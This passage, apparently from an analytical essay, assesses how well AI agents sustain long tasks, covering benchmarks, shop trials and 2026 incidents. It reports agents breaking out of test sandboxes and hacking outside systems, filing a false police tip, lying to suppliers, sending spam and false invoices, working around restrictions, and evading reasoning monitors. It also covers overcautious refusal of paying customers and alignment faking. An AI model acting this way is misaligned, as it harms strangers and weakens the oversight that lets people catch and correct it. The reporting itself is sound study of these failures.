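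These models date from 2025, and in both experiments the agent had to choose between two opposing goals. *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent evidence from ordinary work. GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 had to build video games from an empty folder, following a written specification of 2,500 to 5,100 words. There were 108 games to build, and the median build took between 2.6 and 7.9 hours, depending on the model. The longest run used 14,407 calls to the model.

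The games were far from complete. The best of the four agents averaged 64.7 out of 100 on tests of whether the game followed its specification. Persistence was not the main problem, since the agents rarely lost track of the goal, according to the development logs. People preferred the games made by agents that tested the running game as well as its code. However, nobody was trying to distract these agents, and a build lasting several hours is much shorter than a year of running a shop.

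Some apparent drift is confusion about what the goal refers to. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes *commitment drift*, in which the goal is missing from the agent's later context, from *binding drift*, in which the goal is still there but the agent no longer connects it to the right object. If the shop's agent stops paying the jam supplier because compaction removed the instruction, that is commitment drift, and repeating the instruction would fix it. Repeating it would not fix binding drift, such as the agent paying the wrong supplier.

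Researchers do not yet agree on how to measure goal-directedness. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), a review of the research, calls the proposed measures early and non-standardised. It also points out that agents are supposed to break a goal into smaller ones and adapt them, so it is often unclear whether a change is drift or good judgement.

### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

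Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by acting in ways that serve no consistent goal. They usually gave a model the same task at least 30 times and divided its errors into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance measures how much the results differ between attempts. A model that chooses the same wrong answer every time has only bias. Hägele and colleagues use the term *error-incoherence* for the share of the error that comes from variance.

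On the programming tasks in SWE-bench, they recorded which tests the agent's code passed. If an agent passes a test with probability p, its expected error on that test is 1 − p, its squared bias is (1 − p)² and its variance is p(1 − p). Error-incoherence for a single test is therefore equal to p:

| How often the agent passes the test | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
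| Never | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 times in 10 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 9 times in 10 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

The agent with the fewest errors has the highest incoherence. The measure describes what kind of errors remain and not how many there are.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. To check whether this was only because harder questions need more thought, the researchers compared answers to the same question that used more reasoning than usual with those that used less. The answers with more reasoning were about as accurate, but their errors were less consistent.

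Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions, but equally or less consistent errors on the hardest questions. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. As the networks got bigger, bias fell faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues interpreted this to mean that the networks learned the right target sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably. They concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the determined pursuit of a wrong goal.

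In *Anthropic's hot mess paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the measure has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. By this definition, a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent, while a highly capable model with tiny, irregular errors is a "hot mess". RobertM also argues that the paper emphasised the few results in which larger models became less consistent, and that a small model's bias may reflect a lack of ability rather than a wrong goal.

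Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, replied that the measure was always about the type of error, not the amount, and that a hidden goal would show up as bias because the model would keep producing the same unwanted outcome. The goal would show up only if the model acted on it during the test. He accepted that parts of the accompanying blog post were sloppy. The revised post by Hägele and colleagues describes the relationship with model size as inconsistent.

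*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* challenges the result on reasoning length, which RobertM had largely accepted. A short argument may plausibly lead to only one or two of the possible answers, while a long one may lead to any of them. Longer answers would then vary more because of the questions, regardless of the model. The comparison within each question does not rule this out.

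Even if the result on reasoning length is right, it is weak evidence about goal drift, because the measure compares separate attempts at a task. An agent could try to fix the same bug in all 30 attempts and fail in a different way each time, with its goal unchanged throughout. The result is more relevant to reliability, since irregular mistakes are harder for an owner to plan around. Averaging several answers to a question reduces the variance, but a shop's agent cannot do this with actions such as sending an email.

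### Goals that nobody assigned

An agent might depart from its instructions because it prefers something else. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, using GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1. Each agent worked through 12 programming requests under a rule that favoured one value over another. In one case, the rule was to pass on user records, under an authorised agreement, without anonymising them. The researchers also added code comments opposing the rule, ranging from a colleague's friendly suggestion to a notice that auditors had found a serious privacy violation. They then repeated the test with the rule and the comments reversed.

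GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 almost never broke the rule against anonymising user records when there were no comments, but they often broke it when there were. When the rule instead protected privacy, comments in favour of more useful data had almost no effect on them. In another case, the rule told GPT-5 mini to skip a security check to save time. It obeyed at first, but by the ninth request it was breaking the rule in every run. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, sometimes exposed private data despite a rule against it.

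The prompts explain part of this, because a comment announcing a mandatory policy change looks much like an instruction, and a careful programmer might well follow it. But the reversed comments worked less well, which should not have happened if the agents were only obeying the latest message. This suggests that the models gave more weight to privacy and security, although the comments on the two sides may not have been equally persuasive.

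That preference is easier to explain, because developers train models to protect private data. It was new only to the person using the agent. The same explanation applies to a better-known 2024 experiment, which Arike and colleagues cite, in which Ryan Greenblatt and others found that Claude 3 Opus sometimes tried to prevent changes to its values without being told to. Those values were largely the ones Anthropic had trained into it.

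A preference that comes from training can still influence what an agent does, just as people get many of their goals from their upbringing. Where the preference came from matters less than whether it leads the agent to make its own plans and pursue them from one task to the next. Saebo and colleagues' agents only chose between two ways of doing a job set by someone else, in small code projects and over a dozen requests. They did not start any projects of their own, which an agent must do to meet ZDNET's definition.

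## Long trials and agents in daily use

The experiments on goals ran for a few hours, but a shop needs a manager for months. Andon Labs, a company that puts AI agents in charge of small businesses to see how they behave, has run longer trials, first in a simulation and then with real money.

### A simulated year with a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) tested whether models could run a simulated vending machine for a long time. Ordering goods, setting prices and paying a daily fee are easy tasks, but the models had to keep doing them over a run of more than 20 million tokens. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed.

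A collapse usually began with a small mistake, such as misreading a delivery date or forgetting an order. The model then treated the mistake as fact. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that it had closed the business, then tried to report the continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI. Models rarely recovered from such episodes. Petersson found no clear link between the collapses and when the context window filled up, so a larger window would probably not have prevented them. The models' earlier mistakes may also have contributed, since most models in Sinha and colleagues' experiment made more errors after seeing errors in their own history.

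Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a harder version. The agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for one simulated year. It searches the internet for suppliers, negotiates with them by email, moves goods from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Suppliers may overcharge, deliver late or go out of business, and unhappy customers can demand refunds at any time. The run ends early if the agent fails to pay the $2 fee for more than ten days in a row. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. The agent has tools for keeping notes and setting reminders.

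The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over several runs. These were some of the scores by mid-November 2026, to the nearest $100:

| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,500 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,400 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,200 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,600 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,200 |

The balance leaves out the cost of running the model, which Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts at $104 a year for GPT-6 Sol and $810 for Astra. Both would still have made a good profit after that cost.

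The best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no sign of getting worse, so they seem to have overcome the collapses of 2025. But their results are still far from the best possible. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* quotes an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, nearly four times the leading model's balance. That figure is not an average of people who took the test, but the gap suggests that the models now lose money mainly through weak business decisions, such as paying too much for stock, rather than by losing track of the job.

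Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth, although it is among the strongest models on most other tests. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report, the model identified the task as a test and recalled details of the Vending-Bench paper. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of the low score. Still, a model that recognises a simulation may behave differently in a real shop, and the score alone does not show whether it would do better or worse there.

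The agent is also instructed that only its bank balance counts, and some models took this literally. Opus 5.5 took about 21% off the prices it had paid its previous distributor and told a new supplier that the distributor had charged those lower amounts. Grok 4.7 refused most refunds. An owner who planned to stay in business would worry about losing suppliers and customers this way, but the simulation ends after one year. Some of the money in the table therefore comes from conduct that a real owner might not want.

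### Claude's shop at Anthropic

In the simulation, a formula determines how much customers buy. Project Vend, which Anthropic and Andon Labs began in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025, had real customers. For about a month, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran a small shop with a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. It could search the web, keep notes, change prices, chat with customers and send requests by email. Andon Labs' staff stocked the shop and acted as the wholesaler.

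Claude was good at finding suppliers for unusual products, but the shop's net worth fell from $1,000 to less than $800. It ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online. It told customers to pay into an account that did not exist, and it sold metal cubes at a loss. It also gave Anthropic's employees a discount, although they made up nearly all its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claude said it would stop offering discounts, but it started again within days.

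Anthropic described a second phase in December 2025. Newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, ran the business, which had expanded to New York and London. The models had a customer database, a web browser and a stock system that showed what each item had cost. Anthropic also required the agent to check costs and delivery times before giving a customer a quote. The quotes became higher and more realistic, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared.

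A second agent, which acted as chief executive, helped less. It reduced the number of discounts, but when customers asked for lenient treatment, it approved about eight requests for every one it refused. Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the procedures at about the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed. People had to think of the checking procedure, which is an ordinary rule that a manager might give a new employee.

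The improved shop could still fail when customers set out to exploit it. Futurism reports on a trial in the *Wall Street Journal*'s offices, where one agent ran the kiosk and another acted as chief executive. They started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) says the newspaper's reporters had systematically manipulated the agent into giving away all its stock. Few customers of an office kiosk would try so hard, but an agent with a public email address can hear from anyone, including professional fraudsters.

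Project Vend was part of a larger effort. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven vending machines, six models and more than 500 customers, with total sales of over $14,000. Agents were thus running small, real businesses by August 2025. People were willing to buy from them, but the sales total doesn't show that an agent can cover its costs.

### Businesses that had to find customers

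Vending machines and office shops have potential customers nearby, but most new businesses have to find theirs. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, a model got a computer, $350 and a working iPhone app with 61 users, and had 24 hours to grow the business. It made several useful changes to the app's code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach more people. At the end of the day, the app had 66 users and no new revenue, and the model had about $100 less than it started with.

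The company then gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that none of them earned anything, and some resorted to spam and false invoices. Almost every agent also chose to sleep for most of the time, though it had the tools to keep working towards the goal. The one running Meta's Muse model slept for more than 40 hours without a break. Waiting can be sensible after sending an offer, since customers need time to reply, but an employee with three days and an open-ended job would normally look for something else to try.

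In early December 2026, Andon Labs published *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a larger test with newer models. Its agents come up with their own business ideas, so it is closer than most tests to ZDNET's demand that an agent set its own goals, though people still chose the overall aim, profit. Faisal (2026) describes the rules in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. Three models each started five businesses, with $1,000 for each business and a bank account, a debit card, email, web hosting and a system for taking payments. They could not send unsolicited messages. They had to deliver within 24 hours and sell something a customer could not get by asking a chatbot.

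All 15 businesses lost money:

| Model | Sales, all five businesses | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra came first because it did very little. It asked for human help 21 times, would not agree to websites' terms of service for its businesses, and spent only $65 advertising each one. It also turned away paying customers because it interpreted the 24-hour rule too strictly. Fable 5.2 found products that people would pay for, including energy reports for builders and printed programmes for funerals, and took in $698, but it spent more than that on advertising and other costs. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people.

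The losses are weak evidence that the agents are bad at business, because few human founders make a profit in their first three days, and Andon Labs did not test people under the same rules. The ranking is also a misleading guide to which model is the best entrepreneur, since an agent that left its $1,000 in the bank would have beaten all three. The clearest result is that Fable 5.2 could start a business from nothing and get several strangers to pay it within 77 hours. It is unknown whether any of these businesses could have survived for a year.

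Two of Andon Labs' other projects could eventually answer that question. Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast episode with the company's founders, discusses a shop in San Francisco that has a three-year lease and human employees. In September, Slashdot summarised the account of a reporter who visited the shop and found no customers and fast-growing losses. The company also put an agent called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm, with a lease and a budget. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) was much more favourable, but it appeared after only two weeks of trading. People may visit once because an AI runs the place, so two weeks of trading or a single reporter's visit is weak evidence of how a business will be doing in the third year of its lease.

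### Ten days of research and eleven days of programming

Agents have done better at long technical jobs, where a person supplies the goal and a test can show whether the result is right. In Nijkamp and colleagues' ten-day trial, the agent had to reproduce a published finding about reinforcement learning. The finding was that training eventually collapses if a model learns from attempts made by a much older version of itself, and that a mathematical correction can prevent this. The agent had to show both effects with a small model and a large one, on shared computers. It ran about 40 experiments and used 2,215 of the 3,000 hours it was allowed on graphics chips.

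A clock woke the main agent 211 times. Each time, it read its files, decided what to do, gave the detailed work to other sessions and wrote down the new state of the project. The harness prevented it from finishing until it had done so. Early on, a session that was supposed to watch a running job stopped too soon, which could leave a computer idle until the next wake-up, so the agent added a rule to every later set of instructions. When the problem happened again, the rule became part of the harness, which then prevented such sessions from stopping early, and the failure did not recur.

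Some of the work was problem-solving. Three sessions had failed to find out why training the large model was so slow, at 958 seconds per step. The main agent then wrote six ranked hypotheses and revised its instructions every half hour while another session tested the hypotheses. The time per step fell to 180 seconds.

The agent still referred 25 questions to the person in charge, about two and a half a day, and that person made nine decisions alone. People had also chosen the question, set the spending limit and designed the harness. The agent had an already published finding to show it what a successful experiment should look like. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had no such guide in their open-ended research projects, and both of their papers were clearly rejected. The two studies also used different models and harnesses, which may help explain the different results.

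A much larger job had a similar advantage. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, and its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how Claude converted about 535,000 lines in 11 days under one engineer's supervision. At an average of nearly 49,000 lines a day, the engineer would have had to read about 100 lines a minute for eight hours a day to read them all, which is too fast for a careful review.

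Supervision on this scale has to rely on automatic tests and on the engineer's judgement about where to look. The old version of Bun already did what the new one had to do, so whenever the two behaved differently, the agent had an error to investigate. People had already decided, over several years, what the product should be, who would use it and which features were worth building. The port is strong evidence that agents can carry out a huge, well-specified job, but it provides little evidence of how well they could have designed Bun from scratch.

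In both projects, a person could also reject the agent's work before anyone depended on it, whereas a shopkeeper's wrong quote reaches the customer at once.

### How long people let agents work

Individual trials can't show what agents do for ordinary users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed a large number of real sessions, many with Claude Code. Among other things, it measured how long each turn lasted, from the user's message until the agent stopped because it had finished, had a question or was interrupted.

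The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. In January, the best Claude model had a time horizon of more than five hours on METR's tasks. Even allowing for agents working faster than people, users were mostly giving them much smaller tasks than the agents could handle.

New users let Claude Code act without approval for each step in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They had apparently moved from checking every action in advance to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong. The longer turns therefore do not mean that these users left the agents unsupervised.

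None of these figures is a success rate. An agent can run for 45 minutes because it is making progress or because it is stuck, and a user may interrupt to correct a mistake or to change the request. The data also predate every model in the Vending-Bench table above, so people may give agents much more freedom now.

Many people who aren't programmers now use agents as personal assistants, such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, which act through the user's own accounts. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada set up Muse accounts in a month and a half (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026).

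The number of accounts does not show how many people still use Muse, what they ask it to do or how often they have to redo its work. If 10 million people each gave an agent one task a day and it got 99% of them right, it would still fail 100,000 times a day. Most of those failures might be trivial, such as a badly worded reminder, but some could be serious, such as booking the wrong flight.

Tests of everyday requests give some idea of how often agents succeed. *OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 104 tasks from work, study and daily life, such as collecting information from the web and turning it into a report or a set of slides. Graders checked 767 requirements. OpenAI's ChatGPT-Agent, an older product, scored 0.626 out of 1. The paper's own harness, running the Chinese model GLM-5.2, scored 0.821 because it split each request into parts and checked the final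 result against the original instructions. It got full marks on 58 of the 104 tasks and no marks on five.

A user of the better system would therefore have had something to correct in nearly half the tasks, though those corrections may be quick. The results can't be applied directly to Dots or Muse, because the requests were harder than asking for a reminder, a language model did the grading, and the tasks produced documents instead of purchases or messages to other people. But they do measure how often an agent's work needed correcting, which the number of accounts does not.

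### Successes that people choose to publish

Published cases are a biased sample of what agents do. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible, three working electronic devices and a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem completed in 30 hours. These achievements show what the models can do at their best, but this is a product announcement, and a list of successes does not show how many other projects the company's engineers tried and abandoned. The Bun port has a similar limitation, because Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and had good reason to publicise the result.

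A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 50 teams each give an agent an ambitious project, and each project has only a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

If only the successful teams write about their projects, readers will almost certainly hear of a success and may never hear of the other attempts.

News reports can be biased in the other direction. Reporters are more likely to cover a shop that buys a live fish than one that orders the right number of crisps, and those who bankrupted their office kiosk were trying to make it fail. Andon Labs also benefits from attention, since it develops a platform for businesses run by agents. Its benchmarks are more informative than its most entertaining anecdotes because they include every run.

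Users also select tasks when they decide what to delegate. Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of routine tasks and 30% of difficult ones. If users learn this and give it 95 routine tasks for every five difficult ones, it will succeed 87% of the time. In a job that is half routine and half difficult, the same agent would succeed only 60% of the time. Satisfied users could therefore have good reason to trust the agent with the tasks they give it, even though it couldn't take over the whole job.

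Anthropic's usage data fit this pattern. Software engineering accounted for about half of agents' actions on its developer platform, and only 0.8% of all actions appeared to be irreversible. People were using agents mostly where tests can catch a mistake and an earlier version is easy to restore. Epoch avoided part of this bias by testing models on its own staff's work, including tasks the staff would not yet have handed over. None of the models met Epoch's standard.

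## Incidents in which agents acted outside their tests

In 2026 several developers found that their agents had acted on other people's computers and websites during tests. Most of these tests measured hacking ability. In a typical one, the agent must find a secret piece of data, called the flag, in a network the testers have built. Testers usually switch off the safeguards that stop customers from using a model for attacks, to see what the model can do without them.

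OpenAI disclosed the first case on 21 July. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), an agent used a previously unknown flaw in the test environment to reach the internet. Over five days it broke into several outside computers and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. METR later investigated and described agents that had an impossible task, looked for a way out and cooperated through an unauthorised message board. Hugging Face's chief executive told reporters he believed there was no malicious intent, according to The Record.

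### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic found three incidents in a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found a fourth in August while collecting transcripts for an independent investigation by METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

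Anthropic explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that one outside partner built all four exercises. The instructions did not specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack. They told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open.

| Agent | What it took the outside systems to be | What it affected | How it ended |
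|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulated internet | Published malicious software that 15 outside machines installed, and entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Other contestants' targets in a replica of the internet | Broke into one outside system and downloaded files | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company that was part of the exercise | Downloaded user records and deleted an account | It lost access |
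| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | Machines set up for the exercise | Took control of an outside system and read one person's private information | It used up its token budget |

In July, Anthropic called the first three incidents closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. In September it withdrew that judgement. It now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue, and were willing to risk harm to finish the task.

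The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. During the run, the model clearly identified signs of the real internet in only 1% of its actions. Separate copies of the model, shown the same material one piece at a time, judged 79% of it to be real. The model could therefore recognise the signs, but rarely did after hours of working on the assumption that the internet it saw was not real.

The researchers also replayed the run and inserted a reminder to leave all other systems alone. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. Arike and colleagues' trading agents had a similar weakness, since they seemed to copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour.

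It is less clear whether Mythos 5 was being dishonest. It gave contradictory answers about possible harm, and acknowledged that harm was possible more often when told that its operators would not read the reply. But Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. When a line in the replayed transcript clearly stated that the system was real, the model never published the software by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

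Opus 4.7 made a more ordinary mistake by assuming that it had permission to use a real company's website because it could reach the site. The company had almost the same name as the model's fictional target, and Opus 4.7 wrote that the website was real. More evidence that the company was real made no difference, but a notice forbidding access cut the share of replays in which it interacted with the site from 69% to 23%. When the researchers asked who had given it permission, it acknowledged every time that nobody had.

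The other two models had lost their targets. The research model's target shut down automatically after 24 hours, and Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. Opus 4.6 tried to abandon the task, but the command to quit did not work, and it tried to give up seven more times. In replays where the research model could end an impossible task without penalty, it always did so within four turns of finding its target gone. A working way to quit might therefore have prevented both incidents. The research model's decision to stop was partly luck, since it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays from that point.

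### Tests with the internet switched on

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran one hacking exercise 122 times with several models and deliberately gave the agents internet access. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the agents created false online identities and tried to get malicious code into a public software project.

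Nobody had told the agents to stay off the internet, and AISI acknowledged that its own design choices had partly enabled the incident. AISI was unsure when, if ever, the agent understood that its actions were real. But it saw signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviors", The Record reports. Anthropic's finding that Claude never tried to conceal its actions applies only to the four cases in the table.

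Google and Meta have confirmed incidents too. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) mentions that Google's Gemini got into the websites of three real companies during a security test in May. Google says the model stopped each time, but the company did not disclose the incident until the *Wall Street Journal* approached it in September. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had broken into another company's systems during testing. Developers may know of other cases they have not published.

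### Ordinary tasks on real websites

These agents had instructions to break into something. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described milder incidents, several of which began with harmless tasks.

In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it came to a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia with a police tip form. It wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description, and submitted the form. Its instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms.

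The site marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic didn't discover the tip until 28 September, and the police called the two-month delay "unacceptable". Anthropic concluded that Claude was producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone. That made little difference to the police, because they had received a false statement that appeared to come from a witness.

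In other cases, the agent tried to get past an obstacle. Claude Mythos Preview needed a university's online tool for a scientific analysis and could not reach it, so it exploited a flaw that let it run commands on the university's server. During a researcher's statistics project, Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee. Anthropic calls this *persistence*, when Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping as it should. The company judged that these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the hacking incidents.

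Everitt and colleagues found this same persistence lacking in the models that took too few measurements of their blocks. An employer wants an agent to keep trying when a supplier does not answer, but not to log in to the supplier's computer to look up the price. Training an agent to try harder could make both behaviors more likely.

### Boundaries, memory and goals

The agent in OpenAI's case needed considerable skill to get out of its sandbox. The agents in Anthropic's hacking cases used a connection that someone had left open by mistake, and those at AISI had been given one. The same agents with the same tasks would have affected nobody if the testers had closed the connection. "Bounded" therefore sometimes describes how people have set up an agent's surroundings, and one can infer little from it about what the agent could do elsewhere.

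None of these effects required long-term memory. Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, sent its tip during a brief automated task. The runs in Anthropic's four hacking cases were much longer, at about 10 to 34 hours of active work, but the agents did not need to remember anything after a run ended. Anthropic also found no goals beyond the assigned task in those cases. This finding is only limited reassurance, because an agent can harm strangers while trying to do what it was told.

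Having an effect is also much easier than doing a job well. Mythos 5 spent most of its session trying to open an account. The 15 machines that installed its software all belonged, Anthropic believes, to security companies checking for malicious programs. The incidents are good evidence that agents can act outside a closed setting, but they are no evidence that one could run a shop for a year.

These incidents also don't establish a general rate of misbehaviour. Anthropic's first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about one in 23,500. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The first figure covers a wide range of tests and may miss some cases, while the second comes from one exercise with internet access and no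 safeguards. Anthropic thinks behaviour as serious as in its four hacking cases is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to attack anything and other safeguards are running. The October cases are a reason to expect smaller violations in ordinary use.

### How the developers responded

Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. It also has monitors that can halt a run when a model tests the limits of its sandbox. Another new monitor, which reads the transcript after the run, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. When it read the transcript without that reasoning, it flagged about half.

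Training may also have contributed. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that rewarded giving up on impossible tasks. It released the other version, which its staff found more usable, and now considers leaving out those exercises a mistake. In a simulated version of the hacking incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These figures are hard to interpret because the newer models took such actions only after writing, correctly, that the situation was simulated.

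AISI no longer gives agents internet access by default in its hacking tests, according to Anthropic. Cutting off access is the most reliable of these measures, but doing so during training could have drawbacks. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from the real world, which an agent cannot do if it trains only in simulations. Anthropic suspects that its models were too quick to conclude they were in a simulation, partly because so much of their training takes place in simulations. If so, an agent trained only in simulations might be more likely to make the same mistake after release.

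### What a test of staying in bounds can establish

OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face incident. It gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. Sol was tested without its production safeguards, so its figure does not measure how often customers would have seen this behavior.

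A fall from 48% to zero is too large to be luck in any test of reasonable size, so Astra does behave differently in this situation. But an agent that scores zero may still overstep occasionally. One that oversteps 3% of the time would complete 100 attempts without a violation about one time in 20. Even after 1,000 attempts without a violation, the true rate could still be 0.3%, which would mean 30 violations a day if users gave the agent 10,000 such tasks daily.

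A larger test would reduce this uncertainty, but it would not show how the agent behaves in a different situation. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, and none of its released models carried out the attack in it. Those models included Mythos 5, which had already attacked real systems and took severely harmful actions in most runs of the other simulation. If Anthropic had used only the Hugging Face simulation, Mythos 5 would have looked as safe as its successors.

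Investigators may also find it harder to learn why an agent overstepped. Much of Anthropic's account of its four cases relies on what the models wrote while they worked, but OpenAI found that models of Astra's class could evade monitors that read their reasoning, mostly in tests where researchers had told them to try.

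## Robots and driverless cars

An agent that runs a shop by email can order jam but can't put the jars on the shelf. In Project Vend, Andon Labs' staff stocked the shop. A robot has to do this physical work itself, and an agent that is excellent at using a computer may still fail at it.

A robot arm holding a jar needs new commands for its joints many times a second, and the jar may slip while the software is still calculating. Training data are also scarce, because nobody has recorded such movements on anything like the scale of written text. Developers therefore record people steering real or simulated robots by remote control. The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a yearly contest in simulated housework, supplies 20,000 such demonstrations of 100 tasks, according to *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026). They total about 1,950 hours, a tiny fraction of the practice OpenAI Five needed for *Dota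 2*.

Trial and error is expensive and risky because machines wear out, can injure people, and need someone to put everything back after each attempt. For *RoboColosseum*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) hired up to 30 full-time operators to run and reset their tests of real robots. They stopped two series of trials early for safety, one after a single attempt.

### Practising in a simulator

A simulator avoids most of these problems, but it is never an exact copy of the real machine. If the simulated friction of a rubber fingertip is slightly wrong, a policy that depends on it may fail on the real hand. *Domain randomisation* addresses this by randomly varying physical properties in the simulator, such as friction or the size of an object, during training. A policy that works across thousands of these variations is more likely to work on the real machine.

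Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, used this method at OpenAI. Training started in a single simulated environment, and the software widened the range of variation as the policy improved. The policy also had a short-term memory, so it could adjust to the feel of a particular object during an attempt. The researchers first tested it on an easier task, turning a block to as many as 50 target positions in a row:

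| How training varied the simulator | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges chosen by people | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Ranges widened automatically, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Ranges widened automatically, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The first two policies were about equally good in simulation, so their simulated scores did not predict how differently they would do on the real hand.

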